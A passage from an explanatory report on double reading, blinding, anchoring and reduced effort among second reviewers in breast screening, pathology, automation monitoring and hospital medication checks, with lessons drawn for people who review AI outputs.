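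The disagreement rate was 3.4% when the two readers read the batch in opposite orders and 3.5% when they read it in the same order. Opposite orders might have raised the rate, since each reader's extra early flags would fall on different women. But according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the readers may have been flagging different women at the start of the batch even in the same order, because readers differ in which features they find suspicious.

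### Does it matter who reads with whom?

Centres usually pair readers by availability. Gommers describes an experiment in which Brennan and colleagues examined all 10,395 ways of dividing 12 radiologists who had read the same test mammograms into six pairs. Double reading was more accurate than single reading in the best arrangements, but did not significantly improve sensitivity in the worst.

It is hard to know in advance which pairings of readers will work well. Gommers and colleagues classified readers in Sweden, England and Norway by whether they detected many or few cancers and flagged many or few women. They used records of 3.6 million screens to compare random pairing with six rules for matching similar or opposite readers. No rule did significantly better or worse than random pairing.

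Individual pairs did differ in how many cancers they flagged. In England, pairs of two high-detecting readers flagged more than 10.5 cancers per 1,000 women, while pairs of two low-detecting readers flagged fewer than 7.6. But a programme has to use all its readers, so pairing strong readers together leaves weaker readers to work with each other.

Each woman in those records had only two readers, so Gommers and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how every reader would have judged every case. In the simulations, pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates reduced the share of cancer-free women flagged by at least one reader from 5.76% to 5.51% in England, with no significant loss of detection. The other pairing rules did no better than random, and some did worse.

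Pairing readers with similar error rates can reduce false alarms. For example, suppose two readers raise false alarms on 2% of sound cases and two others on 10%, all independently. Matched pairs flag 4% and 19% of sound cases, an average of 11.5%, while mixed pairs each flag 11.8%. Mixed pairs do better on misses. If two readers miss 10% of faults and two miss 30%, again independently, matched pairs miss 1% and 9%, an average of 5%, while mixed pairs miss 3%. A manager assigning reviewers to AI outputs might therefore do better to pair a weak reviewer with a strong one if misses are the main concern, though the advantage would shrink if the two tended to overlook the same faults.

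Differences in training may matter more than such pairing rules. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 Dutch film mammograms. Two radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, examined each mammogram before two radiologists did, and the radiologists did not know the radiographers' conclusions. Adding a second radiologist raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. When radiologists then reviewed the mammograms that only the radiographers had flagged, sensitivity rose to 73.2%.

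The radiographers' flags led to the detection of 36 more cancers after two radiologists had read every image. The second radiologist had also added a net 36, finding 37 that the first had missed but agreeing in discussion to dismiss one that the first had flagged. One would normally expect a later check to find fewer, so the radiographers were probably noticing things that radiologists tended to overlook. But the radiographers worked as a pair, so this extra layer took two more people.

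The radiographers' flags could have led to the detection of more cancers. Only the radiographers had flagged 713 of the mammograms, and the reviewing radiologists recalled just 122 of these women. Of the women who were not recalled, 28 had cancers that were found before or at the next screening round. The radiologists had dismissed 28 of the 64 cancers that the radiographers correctly flagged, or 44%. A reviewer with different training is of limited use if the people who make the final decision do not believe the flags.

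The eight radiologists' sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and the length of their screening experience was unrelated to how many cancers they detected. The two who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only second readers caught. An average gain from double reading can therefore depend heavily on a few readers.

### Second opinions in pathology

Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, studied skin growths that range from harmless moles to melanoma. They asked 187 US pathologists to each sort 48 samples from a set of 240 into five classes of severity. Three experts had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every sample.

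The researchers then combined these separate readings by computer to simulate second opinions. If two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis became final. If they disagreed, the researchers added a third reading and used the majority diagnosis, or the middle one when all three differed. The pathologists never saw each other's conclusions, unlike most consultants in practice.

Pathologists reading alone disagreed with the reference diagnosis on 47.9% of readings. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult samples, so this is not an everyday error rate. A second opinion on every sample lowered the disagreement rate only to 44.8%. The share of diagnoses that were too severe halved, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%.

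Choosing which samples to re-read made a considerable difference:

- When the first pathologist asked for a second opinion, as they did on 43% of readings, the error rate fell to 45.5%. This achieved about three quarters of the gain from re-reading everything.
- When the computer obtained second opinions only on diagnoses of melanoma, using three different cut-offs for severity, the error rate stayed between 48.0% and 48.5%.

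Re-reading only the melanoma diagnoses could correct some that were too severe, but could not catch melanomas that the first pathologist had diagnosed as something milder. It also let later readers overturn correct diagnoses. When only diagnoses of thicker melanoma received a second opinion, the share of thicker melanomas that ended up with too mild a diagnosis rose from 27.9% to 33.6%. Yet the pathologists reported that their laboratories required second opinions most often for these diagnoses. An organisation that double-checks only the AI outputs its first reviewer has flagged would likewise reduce false alarms but could not catch anything the first reviewer had missed.

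The largest gains came from specialist training. Piepkorn and colleagues compared general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who have additional qualifications in skin disease.

| First opinion | Second opinion | Third opinion, if needed | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | None | 52.8% |
| General | General | General | 50.1% |
| General | General | Specialist | 46.0% |
| General | Specialist | Specialist | 40.7% |
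| Specialist | None | None | 40.5% |
| Specialist | Specialist | Specialist | 36.7% |

A specialist working alone did as well as a general pathologist backed by up to two specialists, and much better than three general pathologists together. On this test, a laboratory with only a few specialists would have done better to give them the difficult samples from the start than to add more general opinions. The simulation still counted the general pathologist's vote, so a laboratory that let the specialist overrule the first opinion might get more from the second reading.

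Second opinions achieved so little partly because the pathologists made the same mistakes. With a majority of three and independent errors at a rate e, the error rate would be

3e² − 2e³

Single pathologists misclassified 27.9% of thicker melanomas. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would misclassify 19%. The simulated rate was 26.0%, even though no pathologist had seen another's opinion. When most readers are wrong about a sample, a majority vote makes the error more likely. Single pathologists misclassified 75.3% of moderately abnormal moles, and second opinions on every sample reduced this only to 73.0%.

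Second opinions improved agreement more than accuracy. Two pathologists working alone gave the same diagnosis 54.8% of the time, while two diagnoses that each included second opinions matched 64.3% of the time. Agreement therefore rose by 9.5 percentage points, while errors fell by only 3.1 points. A laboratory that judged its second opinions by consistency would have greatly overestimated how well they worked.

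Breast biopsies show a similar pattern. In 2016, Elmore and colleagues simulated 12 strategies for getting second opinions on biopsies. According to a summary by Piepkorn and colleagues, second opinions improved agreement on benign samples and invasive cancers, but less so on samples with intermediate abnormalities.

Second opinions can do much better when the question is narrower. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a study of 41 Chinese centres, pathologists scored stains that help doctors choose a breast cancer treatment. Single readings agreed with the reference score 81% of the time, and readings that included a second opinion agreed 91% of the time, so the error rate fell by about half. However, single readers misclassified one difficult sample 83% of the time, and the error rate for that sample was still 46% after a second opinion.

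## Does seeing the first verdict bias the second reviewer?

From July 2009 to July 2011, a breast screening programme in the south of the Netherlands alternated each month between showing the second radiologist the first one's verdict and hiding it. The programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged. In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues followed the women for two years and compared 44,491 blinded readings with 42,996 unblinded ones.

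Sensitivity was 83.1% with blinding and 75.5% without it. For every 1,000 women, blinded pairs found 7.4 cancers and another 1.5 appeared as interval cancers, compared with 6.5 and 2.1 for unblinded pairs. Differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result, because the total cancer rate was about the same in both groups. Differences between centres are also unlikely to explain it, because one programme used both methods in turn.

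Blinding also produced more false alarms, in 2.6% of women instead of 2.2%. Cooper and colleagues, who review the Dutch work alongside their own English study, report about 2.4 more biopsies with benign results per 1,000 women. But blinding led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found per 1,000 women, so roughly one in five of the extra recalls found a cancer, close to the programme's average.

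This programme recalled every woman the first reader flagged, so a second reader could change the outcome only by flagging a woman the first reader had passed. The unblinded pairs must therefore have missed cancers because second readers flagged too few of the women their colleagues had passed, or because first readers worked differently when a colleague could see their verdicts.

The same team later counted the disagreements in 84,927 examinations, about half of them read by each method. Blinded readers disagreed about 830 of the 1,452 women recalled, and unblinded readers disagreed about 346 of 1,188. If first readers flagged equally many women under both methods, then seeing the first verdict led second readers to endorse about 220 more of the first readers' flags and add about 260 fewer of their own. These counts can't distinguish anchoring from reduced effort, since a reader who sees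 an all-clear may search less hard.

### English readers copied recalls but not all-clears

Cooper and colleagues had far more data, from 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, but the centres did not alternate between methods on a planned schedule. They modelled how the second reader's recall rate depended on the first reader's decision and on whether the second reader could see it. The figures below are for a woman attending her first screen.

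| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, blinded | Second reader recalls, unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| All-clear | 2.33% | 2.32% |

English second readers thus appear to have copied some recalls but no all-clears. In England, a copied recall can bypass arbitration. If the first reader flags a harmless shadow and the second goes along with it, many centres will recall the woman because the two agree, without consulting an arbitrator who might have dismissed the flag.

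The size of the effect fits this explanation. Across all screens, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first readers' recalls when blinded and 33.0% when unblinded. First readers flagged 39,407 women for recall in the unblinded group, so second readers disputed about 2,200 fewer of these decisions than they would have at the blinded rate. The centres also recalled about 1,400 more women in that group than they would have at the blinded group's recall rate. The missing disputes could account for all of these extra recalls if arbitrators would have decided against recall in about two thirds of them, which is plausible for English arbitrators.

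After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women in the blinded group and 4.16% in the unblinded group. Positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. Sensitivity was practically the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. Blinding was associated with about two more disputes and two fewer recalls per 1,000 women, which is worthwhile if a few minutes of an arbitrator's time are less of a burden than a day at an assessment clinic.

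However, blinding may not have caused all of this. Of the 43 centres, 14 blinded nearly all second readings, 23 blinded almost none, and 6 used a mixture, so the comparison is mostly between different centres. Centres that chose blinding may have had more experienced readers or served different populations. First readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, by 0.26 percentage points. The gap for second readers was 0.45 points, so more than half of it could reflect differences between centres.

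Cooper and colleagues offer two other explanations for the first readers' behaviour. First readers may decide differently when they expect a colleague to see their verdict, or regular blinded reading may train everyone to judge more independently. Within the six mixed centres, blinding was also associated with 12% lower odds of recall. That comparison is fairer, though it was still not randomised.

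The evidence that second readers copied recalls is stronger than the evidence that copying changed outcomes. Second readers at unblinded centres recalled more of the women whom the first reader had flagged, but not more of those whom the first reader had passed. If they were simply more willing to recall women, they should have recalled more of both groups.

A second reader can reasonably give weight to a colleague's flag. In this English cohort, about one in seven women whom a first reader flagged had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of all women screened. But the programme treats the two verdicts as separate votes, so when the first reader's flag influences the second reader's verdict, the same suspicion is counted twice.

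How much the first verdict sways the second reader seems to depend on who gave it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in north-east Scotland, where the second reader starts out blinded to the first verdict but can choose to see it. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less with those who were less experienced. Similar skill alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because two readers would then agree equally often whichever of them went first.

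The Scottish records do not show which second readers looked at the first verdict. Agreement within a pair had no measurable link with how many cancers the pair found or how many women the service recalled. However, the researchers had no data on interval cancers, and some pairs had read only about a hundred examinations together. Agreement had its clearest effect on workload. A pair with an agreement score of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair scoring 0.4.

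### How far do arbitration rules explain the difference?

Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second raised sensitivity by 7.6 percentage points in the Netherlands but made no difference in England. The obvious explanation is that Dutch women were recalled if just one reader flagged them, whereas in England an arbitrator had to uphold a lone flag. Discouraging second readers from raising lone flags would therefore cause more missed cancers in the Dutch programme than in the English one.

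The Dutch team tested this by randomly assigning a third radiologist to each disputed examination and asking afterwards whether that radiologist would have recalled the woman. The table combines these results with the English ones, using figures from Cooper and colleagues.

| Programme | Sensitivity, blinded | Sensitivity, unblinded | Recalled, blinded | Recalled, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
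| Dutch, every disagreement recalled | 83.1% | 75.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Dutch, simulated arbitration | 76.0% | 72.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| English, actual arbitration | 82.4% | 82.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

With arbitration, the Dutch advantage from blinding would have shrunk from 7.6 points to 3.3, because blinded readers disagreed more often and so gave an arbitrator more correct flags to dismiss. This suggests that the rule for disagreements explains a little over half of the advantage. The arbitration was simulated, with no patient awaiting the decision, so real arbitrators might have been more or less cautious.

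The remaining 3.3 points are harder to reconcile with the English result. Allowing for sampling error, the English figures are consistent with a gain of only about 1.3 points, though differences between centres could have hidden a larger one. First readers at the unblinded centres recalled more women. If second readers there were equally quick to recall, they should have flagged more of the women their colleagues had passed than blinded second readers did. They flagged the same share, so some of them may have been deferring to all-clears.

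Another possibility is that the rule changes how readers behave. A Dutch reader who flagged a woman after seeing a colleague's all-clear sent her for further tests, while an English reader who did so was only asking for another opinion. Readers may defer to an all-clear more readily when disagreeing has immediate consequences. Neither study tested this, but it would matter in any organisation where a second reviewer's objection is enough on its own to block an AI output.

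In the projections, blinded reading with arbitration would have caught about as many cancers as unblinded reading without arbitration (76.0% against 75.5%), while recalling about a quarter fewer women. The loss of sensitivity from arbitration may be avoidable. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* that arbitrating only disagreements over low-suspicion findings reduced recalls without reducing sensitivity, whether or not the readers were blinded.

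### What happens when pathologists see a different diagnosis?

The mammography studies compared months or centres, so the readers' effort and habits may have varied along with the blinding. Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles, led a randomised trial that better isolated the effect of seeing the first verdict, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In the trial, 149 dermatopathologists each examined 18 skin samples and sorted them into the five classes of severity that Piepkorn and colleagues had used.

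At least a year later, the participants examined the same 18 samples again without knowing they had seen them before. For a random selection of the samples, they also saw a real diagnosis by another dermatopathologist. The researchers always chose one that was either more or less severe than the participant's own earlier diagnosis. For the rest, they told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available.

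Those remaining samples show how often pathologists change their diagnoses without prompting. Compared with that baseline, participants were 1.52 times as likely to make their diagnosis more severe after seeing a more severe one, and 1.38 times as likely to make it milder after seeing a milder one. If, say, 20% of diagnoses would have become more severe anyway, seeing a more severe opinion would raise that to about 30%.

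Participants also abandoned correct diagnoses. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that when participants had originally classified a sample correctly, seeing a more severe diagnosis made them 1.96 times as likely to move to a more severe, and therefore wrong, class. For samples they had originally got wrong, the figure was 1.46. Pathologists weren't necessarily easier to sway when they were right, because they probably changed correct diagnoses less often to begin with, and a larger multiple could still mean fewer changes.

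Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022) reports that, in a survey before the trial, 85% of participants preferred to receive the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion, and none thought it had a great influence on them. About 31% said it did not influence them at all. According to MDedge, seeing a more severe diagnosis made this group 1.29 times as likely to move upwards and those who admitted some influence 1.64 times as likely, but the difference could easily be chance. The two groups were almost equally likely to move downwards. An employer therefore can't rely on reviewers' own reports to find out whether they are anchoring.

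The trial probably shows a stronger effect than an average case would produce, since skin samples like these are unusually hard to classify. In the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*, Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggested this as a reason for the large shifts, but added that hard cases are also where second opinions matter most. However, the participants were experienced specialists who knew they were in a study, both of which may have made them more resistant to the first diagnosis than pathologists in general.

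### Why did unblinded second opinions still improve accuracy?

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), a team that included Elmore, also compared blinded and unblinded second opinions directly in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*. They used 100 skin samples with a reference diagnosis from three experts. For blinded opinions, they combined separate readings by 74 dermatopathologists in groups of three. For unblinded ones, 151 dermatopathologists gave second and third opinions after seeing the earlier diagnoses. In both cases, they decided the final diagnosis by the same majority rule as Piepkorn and colleagues.

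| | One reviewer | Three blinded reviewers | Three unblinded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three in the same class | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three in the same class when the final diagnosis was wrong | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |

In Kerr and colleagues' study, unblinded second opinions improved accuracy as much as blinded ones, and the result was similar for the 45 most challenging samples. They did not randomise reviewers between the two methods, and the confidence intervals are compatible with a difference of a few points either way. Still, the results show no sign of the harm the trial might lead one to expect.

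The two results are compatible because the trial showed participants only diagnoses that differed from their own. Whenever a participant had been right at first, the diagnosis shown was wrong, so its influence could only do harm. In ordinary practice the first opinion is often right, and an anchored reviewer will sometimes avoid a mistake by following it.

If two reviewers are equally accurate, these gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose that, working independently on 100 cases, both would be right in 50, only the first in 15, only the second in 15, and neither in 20. Each is right 65% of the time. If the second reviewer instead sees the first verdict and adopts it in a third of the cases where only one of them would be right, the second reviewer corrects 5 mistakes and makes 5 new ones. The second reviewer's accuracy stays at 65%, but the two disagree in 10 fewer cases.

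If anchoring suppresses a disagreement, the harm depends on how well the disagreement would have been resolved. One can calculate from Kerr and colleagues' figures that when three blinded pathologists disagreed at all, their combined diagnosis was right only about half the time, so suppressing such a disagreement would have lost little accuracy. Arbitrators in English breast screening dismiss thousands of false alarms while missing few cancers, so suppressing a disagreement there does more harm.

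Disagreement is also a useful warning. If a laboratory ordered further tests whenever its three reviewers disagreed, it would catch 81% of the wrong diagnoses under blinded review but only 70% under unblinded review. Unblinded reviewers also trusted agreement too much. Those who gave the third opinion rated their confidence 0.56 points higher on a six-point scale when they agreed with both colleagues, a considerable difference given that nine in ten ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Seven of 16 unblinded groups gave one of the thicker melanomas a final diagnosis at least two classes too mild, and in two of those groups all three pathologists agreed.

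When several people review an AI output in turn, average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to hide the first verdict. A manager who sees three signatures on a document may reasonably take them as three separate opinions. If the later reviewers could see the earlier approvals, the signatures are weaker evidence than they look, even if the document is no more likely to be wrong.

Blinding has a drawback in pathology too. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that the first report may contain critical information, and that whether to read it should depend on the case. The second pathologist could receive much of that information without the diagnosis, but a description of what the first pathologist saw will often reveal the diagnosis.

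Kerr and colleagues propose that the second pathologist examine the case without knowing the first opinion, and that the two then discuss any disagreement. Most of the pathologists they surveyed already looked at the slides before reading the first opinion, but they read it before settling on their own. The missing step is to write down the initial view. Without that record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the second pathologist agreed independently or was persuaded.

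### When is it better to start from an earlier answer?

A second reviewer whose job is to correct someone else's work has to see the first verdict. Psychologists have studied this arrangement as "sequential collaboration", the process by which Wikipedia articles develop. One person gives an answer, and each later person sees the latest version and either keeps it or changes it.

Judgments made in sequence have been more accurate than research on anchoring might suggest. Mayer and Heck (2025), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, describe their earlier experiments, in which chains of four or six people answered general-knowledge questions or placed European cities on a map. Answers became more accurate along the chain, and changes became rarer and smaller. The final answers were as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers, and sometimes more accurate. Such averages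 are hard to beat because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Chains seem to work because people can leave an answer alone. Someone who knows little about a question can keep the existing answer, whereas averaging would give their guess as much weight as an expert's. Mayer, Broß and Heck (2023), in *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, tested this explanation in three experiments. In one, 281 people placed 17 cities on maps without help, which measured their knowledge, and then saw another 40 cities already placed with varying accuracy. People with more expertise more often changed the placements they saw, and improved them more. In full chains, the final answers were also more accurate when experts came later, since fewer people could then undo their corrections.

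Mayer and Heck turned this into a formula for the probability P that someone changes the answer they see:

P = G + (1 − G) × 4 × [Φ((y − T)/s) − ½]²

Here y is the displayed answer, T is the correct answer, and s is the spread of answers the person finds plausible, which is wider for hard questions and for people with less expertise. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is the person's general tendency to change answers. For example, if the displayed height of the Eiffel Tower is 360 metres and the correct height is 330, then, ignoring G, a person with a spread of 60 metres has about a 15% chance of changing the answer, and a person with a spread of 15 metres has about a 91% chance.

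The formula depends on the generous assumption that each person's plausible answers centre on the truth. Mayer and Heck acknowledge that this can fail. It would fail for two reviewers who share a misconception, because both would find the wrong answer plausible and leave it in place. Adding more people to the chain would then make the answer more stable but no more accurate.

Anchoring also occurs in these chains. The model assumes that people who change an answer stop short of the one they would have given without seeing it, and Mayer and Heck cite a reanalysis of their data by Rebholz and colleagues in which the displayed answer strongly influenced the new one. The chain can still improve because even a partial correction usually brings the answer closer to the truth. A yes-or-no verdict can't be partly corrected, so a reviewer who is half persuaded that a mammogram is suspicious must still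 either recall the woman or clear her.

Information about the previous person had surprisingly little effect. Mayer and Kimmerle (2025), in *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration*, ran five experiments in which people saw an icon describing the person who had supposedly given the earlier answer. Labels for expertise, gender or arbitrary group membership made no significant difference in four of the experiments. In the largest, with 878 people, an expertise label had a detectable effect, but it was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set as meaningful. This seems to conflict with the Scottish finding that second readers agreed more with experienced colleagues. But an icon showing that a stranger had training in estimating dots is a weak signal compared with a senior colleague's name on a case where a mistake could harm a patient.

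The experiments also favour visible answers because participants, unlike most professional checkers, did not have to stay alert for rare errors in work that was nearly always right. In Mayer and Kimmerle's dot-counting task, the displayed answers were either correct or 35% or 70% too high or too low, so participants often had reason to change them. A mammogram reader sees cancer in fewer than 1% of women, and someone checking a good AI system may approve dozens of outputs in a row before reaching one with a serious fault.

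Mayer and colleagues also restrict their claims to tasks in which people can recognise a correct answer, even if they couldn't have produced it. Checking a date in an AI-drafted report against its source meets that condition, but judging whether the report's overall conclusion is fair usually doesn't. A reviewer who starts from someone else's approval of the conclusion therefore has less basis for correcting that approval.

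When the second reviewer sees the first verdict may matter as much as whether they see it. In related research on advice-taking, participants answer a question, see someone else's answer, and can then revise their own. Mayer and Kimmerle explain that these participants typically give the other person's answer too little weight, whereas people in a chain, who see the earlier answer before forming their own, rely on it heavily. Having the second reviewer record a verdict before seeing the first should therefore reduce anchoring, but it may also make that reviewer slower to give up a mistaken verdict, which is a reason to have someone else settle the disagreement.

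## Do reviewers make less effort when someone else also checks?

Blinding does not rule out social loafing. The mammography studies cannot show whether it happens, because they recorded what readers decided but not how hard they looked. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have measured effort directly in simulated jobs where a computer logs every check a person makes.

### Two people watching the same automated system

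In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people, all but one of them students, to run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants calculated orders for chemicals, changed coolant, and supervised an automated system that assessed the plant's reaction chambers. The system made 144 assessments, such as "temperature high". To verify an assessment, participants had to click on two readings, starting within five seconds. The researchers led participants to believe that the system was reliable but not perfect, although it never made a mistake.

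One group worked alone, while the other believed they shared the supervision, but not the other two tasks, with a partner at the next workstation. Partners could not see each other's checks, and the researchers said they would evaluate only the pair's combined performance.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 assessments on average, while people with a partner each checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had worked as hard as the people working alone, and had chosen independently which assessments to check, they would have covered about 137. Reduced effort therefore removed about half of the expected gain, and the experiment was too small to show whether the remaining gain of 13 assessments was real.

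The difference grew during the session, as people with a partner checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more. Pairs were clearly ahead mainly in the first eight minutes.

Nothing went wrong in that simulated plant, so the missed checks had no consequences. Missed checks did have consequences in two later experiments, where the automation sometimes failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people who shared the monitoring caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The partners' combined performance was no better than one person's.

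Some participants with a partner expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as often as people working alone and caught about as many failures, so their pairs did better than a single person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already found a similar pattern among 46 participants. Those who had a partner and expected no feedback checked less than people working alone and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting individual feedback reduced this effect.

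The feedback was due only after the task, so people monitored better because they expected it, not because they learned from it. That expectation may not last for years in a workplace, particularly if managers collect the figures but never discuss them. Individual feedback also requires individual records. If a log shows only that a team approved an AI output, nobody can tell who opened the sources and who just clicked "approve".

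Earlier aviation studies also found that two people were no better than one at avoiding errors with automated systems, but they did not measure how much each person checked. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who assumed that loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15% for every person added. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

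### One checker after another

Document reviewers usually work in turn, so the second reviewer can start from the first one's results. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in two experiments published in 2022, which Cymek (2024) summarises in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants again did three tasks at once, one of which was to check the quality of chemicals, either alone or as the first or second of two checkers.

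In one experiment, second checkers could not see the first checker's ratings, and neither checker made less effort than people working alone. In another, second checkers saw ratings from a highly reliable partner and checked much less. First checkers kept up their effort, perhaps because they knew that a colleague would see their results. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) add in *Lean back or lean in?* that the second checkers cut back over time, as they learned that their partner made almost no errors. The second checkers then missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone did. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than one person.

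Cymek then tested whether second checkers would also make less effort when they had no competing tasks. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which represented a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F. Of the 320 images, 32 contained an E. The images stayed blurred until participants moved a sharpening tool over them, so the computer could record how much of each image they searched and for how long. Sixty people took part in the blinded experiment and 57 in the unblinded one.

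| | One person alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Unblinded: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Unblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Unblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the blinded experiment, inspectors with a partner searched about as long and covered about as much of each image as those working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets. Two people who each found 40% would together find about 64% if their misses were independent, so these pairs lost nothing to reduced effort. They also raised more false alarms than one person, 3.0 compared with 1.6.

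In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors. Neither group differed significantly from people working alone, so part of the gap may come from first inspectors working harder than usual because a colleague would see their marks. Less time also doesn't always mean less care, since an inspector who sees a correct mark around a target doesn't have to search for it.

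The 67% figure for unblinded pairs needs some caution because the marks that second inspectors saw came from a script, not from their partners. The script marked every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, to imitate a good colleague who becomes tired or distracted. The 67% comes from the last quarter and combines what real first inspectors found with what second inspectors found when they saw no marks. It shows that second inspectors can still catch many targets when a reliable colleague lapses, but it does not measure how well they would do if they saw a real partner's hits, misses and false alarms.

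Second inspectors might have worked harder with a real partner. First inspectors found less than half of the targets, and Cymek suggests that seeing such moderate work could lead a second inspector to compensate. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. A second reviewer of an AI system's drafts may likewise be least careful when the first reviewer is very good, which is also when any remaining errors are probably hard to spot.

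### Why the two arrangements gave different results

Both partners made less effort in the plant simulations, but only the second checker did in the unblinded sequences. When only the second checker makes less effort, the gain from a second check can shrink but can't become a loss.

The gain also depends on how much one person misses. Suppose two people err independently and each catches 25% fewer failures when sharing the task. By the earlier break-even reasoning, the pair does no better than one person working alone only if that person would catch about 89% or more. A rate that high is plausible in the plant, where anyone who clicked on both readings could see whether the system was right. In the simulated mammograms, one person found only about 40% of the targets. Even if sharing the task had reduced this by a quarter, to 30%, two independent inspectors would still have found 51%.

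Checking whether an AI copied figures correctly from a table resembles the plant task, because one careful person can catch nearly everything. Looking for a subtle flaw in a long argument is more like searching the mammograms, where one person can miss more. A second reviewer is therefore more likely to be worth adding when the task is to find subtle flaws, even if that reviewer makes slightly less effort.

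Neither point explains why people kept up their effort in the blinded sequences. The blinded inspectors of the simulated mammograms, like the plant monitors, couldn't see their partner's results and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the pair. Competing tasks may have led the plant monitors to make less effort, but the blinded checkers in the 2022 experiment had competing tasks too. The plant monitors may also have relied on the machine, because they were checking a system that was usually right, while the mammogram inspectors had to find every target themselves. None of these experiments had people do the same task both simultaneously and in sequence, so the tasks, rather than the timing, may explain the different results.

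### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Their policies often call for an independent check, in which each nurse compares the medicine with the prescription and works out the dose without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some of this information, for example by saying, "This should be 5 milligrams. Can you check it?"

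In practice, nurses rarely check independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers at a children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of these doses. Of the doses that required one, only 1% received an independent check, while 93% received a primed one.

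The observers recorded about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 doses with an incomplete check or none. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except wrong timing. After adjustment for differences in nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore found no significant benefit from double-checks, almost all of which were primed, but a moderate benefit remains possible. The comparison group was small, because only 231 of the doses that required a double-check went without a complete one.

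Double-checks looked more useful when nurses chose them. Policy made a second check optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses carried one out for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these 416 doses, although nearly all of the checks were primed. A nurse who asks for a check may be unsure about something specific and can direct the colleague's attention to it. The doses may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, so the result does not prove that voluntary checks work better.

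Westbrook's team later tested independent checks in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Westbrook writes that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. Together, though, pairs checking independently caught 78% of the errors, compared with 66% for single nurses. If two nurses had each caught 66% and missed errors independently, they would have caught about 89%, so the pairs achieved about half of that possible gain.

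Experienced nurses accounted for the improvement. They caught 83% of errors with independent double-checks and 63% with single checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67% with double-checks and 73% with single checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. They may have relied on the colleague to catch whatever they missed, as the researchers believe, though an unfamiliar procedure might also have distracted them.

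#### Why the second check becomes a formality

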